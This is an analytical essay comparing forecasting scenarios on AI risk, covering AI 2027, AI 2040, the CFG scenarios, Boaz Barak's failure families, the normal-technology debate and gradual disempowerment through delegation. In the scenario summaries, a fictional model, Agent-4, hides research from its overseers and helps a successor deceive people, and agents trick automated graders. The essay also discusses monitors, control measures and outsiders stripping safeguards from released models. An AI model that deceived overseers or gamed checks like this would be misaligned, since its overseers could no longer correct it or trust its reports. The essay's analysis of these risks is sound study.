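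The AI Futures Project's slowdown ending begins when OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated, frozen copies about earlier work, and the copies contradict one another. After finding that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to understand the inside of an AI model and has hidden this from them, the researchers shut it down.

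OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, and they use what they learn to train an aligned successor. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. The president restores the lead by shutting down the AGI projects of five American rivals and moving most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

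This outcome is far better than extinction, but the aligned superintelligence answers to a committee of only 10 to 20 technology executives and government officials. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the committee happens to use its power in ways that are largely good for the world. The authors found this ending harder to write than the first, and they do not recommend it as a plan. Reaching it from the same starting point required the right vote, an enormous advantage in chips and a fairly benevolent committee.

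### AI 2027 compared with events

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than in the story. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. AI's contribution to research speed was also behind, mainly because the starting estimate had been too high. A trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project later replied that correcting the starting estimate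 arguably makes the grade too harsh, since AI's contribution did grow during the year.

The overall figure of 65% is an average across categories of prediction, used because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want that subject to dominate the result. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%.

At 65% of the original pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and January 2027 become about 32 months. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in chips and staff to slow, so their adjusted range is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

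A good grade for 2025 is weak evidence for the scenario's later predictions. *AI 2027* relies largely on extending existing trends up to the end of 2026, and describes its predictions after that as much less certain. Revenue figures and coding scores don't test whether an AI that does research would develop hostile goals, or whether a committee would ignore the signs. The authors also graded their own work, although they published every prediction and result. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone unconnected with the project, checks the predictions one by one and lists the evidence on each side.

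Forecasters at FutureSearch, an outside group, studied the scenario's models before it was published. They found the story farfetched and expected superhuman coders to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, FutureSearch judged many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

The story gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less. This error affects the plot, because a company with so small a lead has less room to slow down, and a vote inside one company decides less of the outcome. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) therefore rewrites the scenario with two strong competitors, each one month behind OpenBrain.

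### AI 2040

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Unlike its earlier scenario, this one is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040; without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the present course was "really scary" and that the change should be spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

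Scott Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country has to behave believably and cheats when it would benefit. Any deal with China must therefore work between governments that do not trust each other.

The deal relies on controlling advanced AI chips, because few companies design them and few factories make them. The two governments take joint control of new supplies, trace existing chips through customer records and visible data centres, and move them to sites that both sides can inspect. The scenario's estimate is that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can, and calculates that this secret project would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

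That hidden 1.5% limits how long the delay can last. Treaties also break down, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. The two governments therefore keep AI advancing, but under a limit on ability that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches the level of the best human minds. They put these systems to work on alignment in guarded data centres, whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

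The slowdown limits AI's abilities much more than its use. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles each year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The state supports everyone else with a dividend, which Alexander puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Hospitals, courts and schools would have to adapt to changes on that scale within a few years, even though superintelligence would still be a long way off.

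Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, they give the systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Alexander argues that this protects humanity from coups and broken treaties, which a longer delay would make more likely. But if the systems were misaligned, people would have given up the means of correcting them. The handover resembles passive loss of control, and it would be safe only if the evidence for alignment were good enough, which nobody yet knows how to achieve.

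The political conditions may be even harder to achieve. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan needs American leaders to accept, by 2028, that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy must be part of China policy. The reader thought a government that believed this would simply take over the AI companies. Under the rule that America acts wisely, the scenario can describe a good outcome without showing how likely it is.

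### Scenarios for testing policy

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG wanted to help officials find policies that would hold up in many possible futures, and says the scenarios are meant to show which policy problems follow from which assumptions, without predicting a single outcome. They differ in whether automated research brings fast progress towards fully autonomous general agents or progress is gradual and levels off, and in whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread among competitors. CFG combined a structured framework with reviews by outside experts, and exchanged informal feedback with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

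One scenario, "Plateau", shows how progress through the stages could stop. Developers run out of good training data, and agents learn to trick the automatic checkers that grade their work. By late 2026 progress has flattened and investment has dried up, though accountants and programmers still use specialised agents every day. Neither the plateau nor the loss of investment has happened in reality.

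The endings depend on whether one last, enormous training run succeeds. If it fails, AI stocks collapse but useful products remain, and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a competitor soon releases an equally capable system that anyone can download, with safeguards built in. Outsiders remove the safeguards in December 2027. Criminals use the altered copies to attack shops, shipping networks and local governments, and nobody can withdraw the files from the internet.

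Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition this is misuse, because people direct the attacks. But the release cannot be undone, and it happens in a scenario where progress is gradual and no company dominates. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, humanity might have been safer from a small committee if no company had had such a large lead. Spreading AI widely protects people against concentrated power but also exposes them to more attackers.

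In "Big AI", a few companies control the best agents, which still need human supervision but plan, write and converse well enough to become part of daily life. In one of its endings, these companies are so powerful that even governments cannot challenge them, and people have lost control to other people rather than to AI.

### Working backwards from failure

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, assumes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly by about 2030, or perhaps 2040, and asks what could have caused it. He writes for himself, not for either institution.

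His main reason for comparing failures is that the cure for one can make another worse. Restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations might stop terrorists from using it, but would also give those organisations more power. He considers five overlapping families of failure:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe.
- Misaligned AI disempowers people or causes mass harm.
- A small group takes power within a democracy.
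- Authoritarian countries gain power over democracies.
- Many smaller failures add up to what he calls a "hot mess".

Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than stories in which one AI system leaps ahead and escapes, because it describes a series of increasingly strong systems in believable institutions. He still thinks the scenario has become less likely. He believes today's models show "bounded misalignment". When they fail at a task, they usually take the instruction too literally or pursue it so eagerly that they break an obvious rule. They don't pretend to do the task while secretly working on a plan of their own.

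If that stays true, developers can use AI to supervise AI. A monitor and the model it watches have different instructions, so they won't share a hidden agenda, and adding monitors makes it more likely that one will notice a failure. The monitor can also be stronger than the model it watches. *AI 2027* assumes the reverse. Agent-4 helps Agent-5 deceive people, and OpenBrain trusts only weaker systems to watch stronger ones. The disagreement is therefore about whether more capable models will start to scheme. Barak can't rule this out, but he expects warning signs if developers monitor models throughout training.

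Barak also replaces the numbered agents with a continuous process in which AI keeps improving itself. Misalignment is then very likely to grow or shrink. If each of 20 rounds of improvement increased it by 10%, it would end up nearly seven times as bad, whereas if each reduced it by 10%, about an eighth would remain. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink through investment and careful work, but he accepts that nobody has shown this yet.

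Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the cause will be a hot mess, with no single event or culprit. Suppose AI agents make thousands of small errors in public services, companies cut the staff who could correct them, and a few officials use AI to avoid scrutiny while courts fall behind. Each problem looks manageable alone, but together they leave people worse off and less able to respond. This could happen without a hostile AI system, and governments would have no obvious moment to intervene. The hot mess is also the hardest of his five families to test, because almost any bad outcome with several causes would fit.

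### Where the scenarios put the danger

| | What people adopt first | Where the threshold lies | Active or passive loss | Assumption that does most of the work | What would avert the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Coding agents, then AI researchers inside one company | December 2027, after senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 | Active, helped by willing delegation | Automated research outruns alignment | Shelving Agent-4 and returning to AI that people can read |
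| *AI 2040* | AI from many companies under a shared ceiling | The handover around 2040 | None if alignment succeeds; passive at first if it fails | Two rival powers can verify a deal | The deal, a long pause and strong evidence of alignment |
| CFG | Specialised work agents in "Plateau"; everyday assistants in "Big AI" | Varies; in one "Plateau" ending, the release of files nobody can recall | Mostly misuse or concentrated human power in these two | Whether AI research automates itself, and who controls the result | Stronger cyber defences, institutions and safeguards |
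| Barak's hot mess | AI in many high-stakes settings | No single point | Mostly passive | Small failures reinforce one another | Better oversight, with AI available to those who do it |

*AI 2027* gives the public the shortest warning, because the decisive system stays inside a company during the most important months. The hot mess gives the longest, but each warning would be easier to dismiss. Public reporting of what companies' internal systems can do would help much more in *AI 2027* than in the hot mess, where the signs are already visible and the difficulty is getting people to act on them together.

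### Whether vivid stories persuade too well

Adding detail to a story can make it feel more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a cause for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

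*AI 2027* gives a cause for every step. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including the US vice president, JD Vance. Readers who remember Agent-4 and the committee's vote may give that path more weight than the many others that nobody has written down. Vivid details can also put people off. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *AI 2040* doubted that such strange material would persuade policymakers.

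The AI Futures Project says its scenario is only a prediction, with no advocacy meant to bring the events about, and that it hopes they never happen. It argues that specific claims let others check who was right, while a general claim that a superintelligence would find a way to win would have taught readers little. It also marked in the text where its uncertainty grew, and offered prizes for the best competing scenarios. It believed hardly anyone had tried to describe a plausible path through superintelligence, and it particularly wanted attempts from people who disagreed.

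This is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but it doesn't remove the psychological effect. AI 2027 had to add a note in November 2025 explaining that its authors did not know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had only been their most likely year. Many readers had evidently taken the title as a date. Competing scenarios are a better remedy than disclaimers, because a reader who has followed a plateau, a treaty and a hot mess in equal detail is less likely to think one future will happen just because it is easy to imagine.

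## How fast AI spreads through the economy

How quickly people adopt each new AI system depends on budgets, habits, laws and how well the product works, although scenario writers can choose whatever pace they like. The staged path assumes that firms and governments put each generation of AI to work before a far more dangerous one arrives. The best-known argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and call it "normal" because they think it will spread as those technologies did, slowly and under human control.

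### From a new model to a changed economy

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its social effects into four stages, the last of which is the slowest.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A more capable language model | Unsolved research problems; the cost of learning from real-world trials |
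| Applications | A coding agent built around the model | Unreliable results; fitting the product into existing systems |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to work with agents | The time people need to learn what the product does well |
| Adaptation | Companies write software for themselves instead of buying it | Reorganising work; changing laws, liability and professional rules |

A high test score shows progress only in the first stage. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a firm can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, which makes it almost useless without supervision. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) complained that none of the agent tests his team examined distinguishes between the two cases.

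Narayanan's team directly measured the reliability of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They checked whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, recognised their own failures and failed in ways people could repair. Accuracy rose steeply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, fully automated or used where the stakes are high, but not all three.

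Small gains in reliability can matter a great deal on long jobs. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right and a job takes 20 steps, it finishes without error 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time.

Even a reliable product may achieve little until people reorganise their work around it. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners gained little when they simply replaced the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after about 40 years, once engineers realised that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it and rebuilt factories around the assembly line. Rebuilding the factories also changed how firms hired and trained people, and it required new labour laws.

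Law and liability slow adoption most where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more ambitious product, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, quotes this evidence at length.

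The AI Futures Project replies that cautious institutions are a poor guide to how fast AI spreads, because individuals now adopt it without asking them. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) instead cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys almost certainly measured different behaviour. A doctor who asks about a drug interaction once a month and one who checks every diagnosis may both count as users.

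### What the surveys count

The US government's main measure of AI use is a Census Bureau survey of businesses, which comes out every two weeks and covers all employers except farms. Until November 2025, it asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any business function", so a firm that uses AI only to draft emails can answer yes.

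On the old question, the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the wording changed, which implies a rise from roughly 6% of firms to 10%. On the new question, adoption was about 18% at the end of 2025. Most of the jump between the two series comes from the new wording, so joining them would make adoption appear to almost double within weeks.

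The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, on the new question alone, adoption stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, ending at 19.8%. Adoption was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* cites an analysis by the office company WeWork that puts the share at 21.7% in July, up from 17.7% in January. If that pace continued, half of American firms would be using AI in about three and a half years.

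That would be fast compared with electricity, but it would show only that firms used AI for at least one purpose. A supplement to the Census survey asked about 15 business functions, from marketing to research, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer. Adopting firms make up only 18% of firms but employ 32% of workers, because large firms adopt more often. The 32% counts everyone employed at those firms, whether or not they use AI themselves.

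The consulting firm McKinsey gets much higher figures. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function. The two surveys count different things. The Census Bureau counts every employer equally, whatever its size. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people around the world, more than a third of them at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion.

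McKinsey's survey, which ran in May and June 2026, is more useful for comparing one year with the next. The share of respondents who said their employer was using AI agents at scale in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in large organisations but stayed at 22% in smaller ones. The share who said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025.

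The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant also stayed flat, at about 6%, which suggests that the flat overall share isn't hiding growing gains among firms that were already profiting. Nearly three-quarters of this small group said they had fundamentally redesigned some of their work because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits the history of electric factories, but it is weak evidence because the same people judged both the profits and the redesign, and a prosperous firm can more easily afford to reorganise.

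The survey also shows that expectations of AI's effects can exceed what happens. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. Still, 39% now expect it to do so in the coming year.

### More code, slightly more software

Surveys rely on what people say about their employers. Software work can be measured more directly, because programmers leave a record of each stage of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines such records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, with data on which AI tools the developers used.

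The economists compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing developers working at the same time would have been unreliable, because many of those without the tool may have been using AI privately. Developers might also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, so the economists matched pairs who were about equally active on the adoption date and over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they also applied the method to coding tools without AI.

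AI increased coding activity much more than the output of finished software. Developers who used AI tools that complete lines as they type made 40% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the increase to 140%, and agents that work alone raised it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions ready for others to use) by 30%.

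Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the need for people to review the code, combine it and decide when to publish it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows. A value this far below 1 means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

A simple version of their model shows how tight the bottleneck is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on checking it, give them equal weight, and set both at 1 to begin with. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

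(½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the amount of code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount raises it by only 26%. If output that is 26% higher then has to pass through another human stage of the same kind, the final gain is 10%.

Customers were another bottleneck. Across four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, though it barely rose on one. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

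The study probably misses some of the benefit because it does not cover software that companies write for their own use. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had used coding agents to build at least one product or feature instead of buying it. The elasticity also reflects the tools and working methods of 2022 to 2026. If AI becomes good enough to do the code review that people do now, the bottleneck will move or disappear.

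### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control

These measurements support the economic half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case but provide little evidence about the other half, which concerns control. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the two sets of arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for lasting human control by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A brilliant trading program that cannot move money has little power. People choose what access to give an AI system, and they can set limits outside the system that it cannot remove by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor also think harm comes from deploying AI rather than developing it, so each step between the laboratory and wide use gives people a chance to intervene.

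They also argue that human ability depends on learning and tools, not just biology. Someone from the ancient world would have the same kind of brain as we do but would be helpless at most modern work without our learning and tools. AI is another such tool, so better AI makes people more capable too. For Narayanan, the contest that matters is between people using AI and AI acting alone, and he thinks people can win it if they refuse to let AI systems run things by themselves.

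Some tasks also leave little room for superhuman skill. No forecaster can predict the exact weather a year ahead, because weather is chaotic. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

For the remaining risk, they rely on methods of control that don't require the AI to be aligned. Companies can audit systems before and during use, watch for unexpected behaviour, and give each program only the access its task requires, a security rule known as least privilege. According to the guide, this kind of control is not even "particularly hard".

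The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limits of performance should lie near human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of trials on real roads, as evidence that real-world conditions limit how fast AI can learn. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to AI's inefficiency at learning from experience, which developers may be able to reduce.

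The group accepts that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work against a much more capable adversary. Ordinary computer security assumes that the defender knows which programs to trust, that attackers have limited resources, and that the law will still be in force after the attack. A hostile superintelligence might break all three assumptions.

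Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power matters more than intelligence. But when they compare people using AI with AI acting alone, they assume that the people can trust the AI helping them. If that AI shares the goals of the system the people are trying to contain, its abilities may not help them. Least privilege, which means giving an AI only the access its task requires, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because auditors will need capable AI to understand capable AI.

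Their position is also partly a recommendation. Narayanan argues that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were aligned, so people should not let it happen. This is a reason to resist handing companies over to AI, but it doesn't make the resistance more likely to succeed.

### The exception for recursive self-improvement

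Narayanan and Kapoor claimed in the original essay that their argument would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In a footnote to the guide, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan included this exception in the first of the three main arguments in his July 2026 keynote, where he called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's effects very different from those of the past.

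He then argued that the exception matters less than many people suppose, because self-improving AI, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence are four separate achievements, and none automatically brings the others. A company might claim self-improvement because its AI had tested thousands of small design changes and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who contribute to AI research would be far harder, since nobody knows how to test creativity reliably. And a new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

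The exception therefore does little to weaken the argument about jobs and economic growth. Faster laboratory research does not shorten drug trials or change labour laws, and Narayanan still holds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The concession is much larger on control. The framework's case for confidence rests on earlier technologies, none of which did the research that improved it. If self-improvement works, that record may stop being a guide when people most need one. Narayanan says he takes seriously the companies trying to achieve self-improvement. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project, which expects a powerful self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years of its reply, is then mainly about AI research.

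The word "discontinuity" also makes it hard to tell when the exception applies. The AI Futures Project forecasts a smooth curve that becomes very steep, with no sudden jump. Observers who wait for a clear break before abandoning the normal-technology view might never see one.

### AI companies adopt first

The most relevant reply to the argument that AI will spread slowly is that the companies building it are also its first users. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the three groups whose adoption matters most. Slow uptake in hospitals or shops would make little difference to the early part of its scenario.

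Most barriers to adopting AI are low inside an AI company. A hospital that wants to use an agent has to buy it, connect it to old record systems, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. An AI company can give a new model to its own engineers before announcing it. The same organisation develops the method, builds the product, learns to use it and reorganises the work, so steps that take years in the wider economy might take weeks. Reliability also matters less, at least where a failed experiment wastes only computing time and a program can check the result.

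The argument shows that adoption can be fast in these companies, but not that research speeds up as much. The bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found could appear there too, with AI producing far more code and ideas than the company has the people or chips to test. Even the fictional company in *AI 2027* runs into this limit. Surveys of ordinary businesses can't measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

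The AI Futures Project finds early signs of rapid adoption in government as well. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. The doubts about doctors apply here too, since an official who asks a chatbot to shorten a memo has not given it any authority. But a system that already had dangerous abilities might need access to only a few important offices.

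### Public adoption as a condition and as a warning

The staged path therefore needs separate assumptions about adoption by different groups. AI can take over AI research only if AI companies use it for that work. A system that gains power by advising leaders, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, also depends on officials listening to it. Only passive loss of control requires AI to be used across much of society, so active loss of control could happen while most firms still used AI for routine tasks such as writing advertisements.

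This also makes public adoption a poor warning sign. The Census survey goes to about 1.2 million businesses. If ten AI companies handed all their research to AI, the national figure would not change, since those companies already report using AI. McKinsey's profit figures and Christiano's test based on the growth of world output would probably not show the change either until the new systems were used outside the laboratory. High adoption can also overstate the risk of losing control, because a country may use many AI tools that only draft letters and can do nothing without a person's approval.

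Public use also affects the danger by helping to pay for the chips and staff that AI companies need. For now, firms seem willing to keep paying. 60% of McKinsey's respondents expect their organisations to spend more on AI next year, although only 37% report any gain in profit. If the gains never came, research funding might eventually shrink, and the later stages would take longer.

Widespread use also makes AI harder to switch off, for the same reason Russell expects an internet shutdown to be so costly. But in a country that used little AI, engineers and officials would have seen fewer small failures and had less practice at stopping them.

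## How control could be lost by delegation, without any revolt

People could lose control of AI by relying on it for too much. This starts when AI becomes cheaper or better than people at some task, such as assessing loans. One company adopts it and cuts its prices, so its competitors must follow or lose customers. People who used to do the task get out of practice, employers train fewer newcomers, and strikes become less of a threat. Governments and companies come to need people's labour, taxes and consent less, so they have less reason to keep people content. By the time people object, the old way of working has disappeared, and restoring it would cost more than anyone is willing to pay.

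People could lose control this way even if everyone acts sensibly. A manager who replaces a slow process with a faster one, for example, is doing her job. Barak's "hot mess" comes from many small failures, but people could also delegate too much to systems that work well.

### Two early accounts

Christiano described one version in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether to vote for her, because nobody can score the result. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so institutions that use it increasingly pursue what they can measure. A police force that has to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes, but it might also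 discourage people from reporting them.

At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the system becomes too complex for them to repair by reasoning about it, so they use AI for the repairs, and that AI also optimizes for something measurable. Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

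The AI researcher Andrew Critch emphasizes competition more in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that does most of their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what he calls a "production web". In one version, these companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Goods become so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

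Critch changes who does what between versions to show that the outcome depends more on competitive pressure than on any particular company or AI system. If one company held back, another would take its place.

The ending of Critch's story depends on a failure of alignment as well as on competition. A fully automated company that did what its shareholders wanted could trade just as fast and still spend its profits on keeping the air breathable. The companies in the story don't do this, because their AI systems' real objectives came out of early training, are opaque, and differ from what people want.

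### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned these stories into a general argument. They think large social systems serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer the systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to run them, so they cannot neglect human needs for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI replaces human labour and thought, the systems will no longer need people, and people will be less able to steer them.

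Most people get their income from work, and their spending guides what companies produce. If wages fell from 60% of national income to 10%, companies would earn much more by serving the owners of AI, or other automated companies, than by serving workers. People would also make fewer of the decisions about what to build and whom to finance.

Culture has also depended on people, because an idea could spread only if people took it up and repeated it. AI systems can now write stories, argue about politics and keep people company. As these systems produce more of what people read and hear, an idea could spread because it exploits human weaknesses or suits the systems that pass it on, even if it makes people's lives worse.

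States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needed them to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and so has less reason to answer to its taxpayers. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI for administration and policing might run efficiently and still hold elections while citizens had little influence over what it did.

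The comparison with oil is suggestive but limited. Norway found its oil after it had become a stable democracy, and it has remained one. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs their work, so we can't infer from its example how a state would behave if it needed neither their taxes nor their work.

Failures in the three areas could reinforce one another. Normally, workers who lose bargaining power can vote for a government that taxes the companies profiting from their loss. That remedy weakens if the government depends on those companies for revenue, and weakens further if voters learn about the issue from AI systems those companies run. The companies can then use their influence to open more work to AI, which further reduces workers' bargaining power.

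### A bank that automates its lending

Suppose a bank has 300 analysts who assess business loans. It needs at least 100 of them to keep essential lending going by hand if its software fails. In the first year, the bank gives the analysis to an AI system and stops hiring juniors, who used to learn the trade by writing the reports that the system now writes. In the second year, the system starts making the lending decisions. In the fourth, another AI system takes over the audits. Each year, a fifth of the remaining analysts leave or lose the skill, and a replacement takes three years to train.

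| End of year | What AI does | Analysts who can still do the work | If the bank began training replacements now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis | 240 | It would always have enough |
| 2 | Analysis and decisions | 192 | It would be short for about a month |
| 4 | Analysis, decisions and audits | 123 | It would be short for about two years |
| 5 | Analysis, decisions and audits | 98 | It would be short at once, for three years |

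Staff could take the work back without a gap until just before the end of the second year. At that point the bank still has nearly twice as many analysts as it needs, and its lending is probably faster and more accurate than ever. The shortage appears three years later, when training can no longer prevent it. By then the audits are automated too. If both AI systems underestimate the risk of lending to a new kind of business, nobody at the bank may be able to see the mistake.

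The bank could try to hire analysts from its rivals, but rivals that automated at the same time would have none to spare. The bank would also lose customers if it took three weeks to make a decision that other banks made in a minute. One bank in this position is in trouble, but society has not lost control, because a regulator could still make every bank keep trained analysts in reserve.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show why even a careful manager might let such a reserve run down. In their model, an organisation uses both staff and an automated checker to find errors. When the checker is better, extra human skill adds less while the checker works, so the organisation spends less on skill. In their main illustration, an organisation with a weak checker finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75% when it first fails. An organisation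 with the best checker keeps up no routine practice, and finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. These figures come from the model and are not based on data from a real workplace.

In the model, the organisation starts rebuilding its skills at once, so the gap between the two shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods. Keeping enough skill to find at least half of all errors during any failure would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. A regulator might think that cheap, but a company with thin margins might not survive it if its rivals didn't pay too.

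Some industries already require everyone to stay in practice. Gan and Gan cite American rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Such rules can still leave out the skill that matters. In 2016 a government inspector found that the US aviation regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand.

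### Evidence on lost skills and deference

The most discussed field evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined the results of 19 experienced doctors at several centres. When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI assistance to 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the criticisms of the study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

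Even if AI caused the whole decline, the result would fall far short of gradual disempowerment. The doctors still performed some procedures without AI, somebody measured their performance, and hospitals could require more practice.

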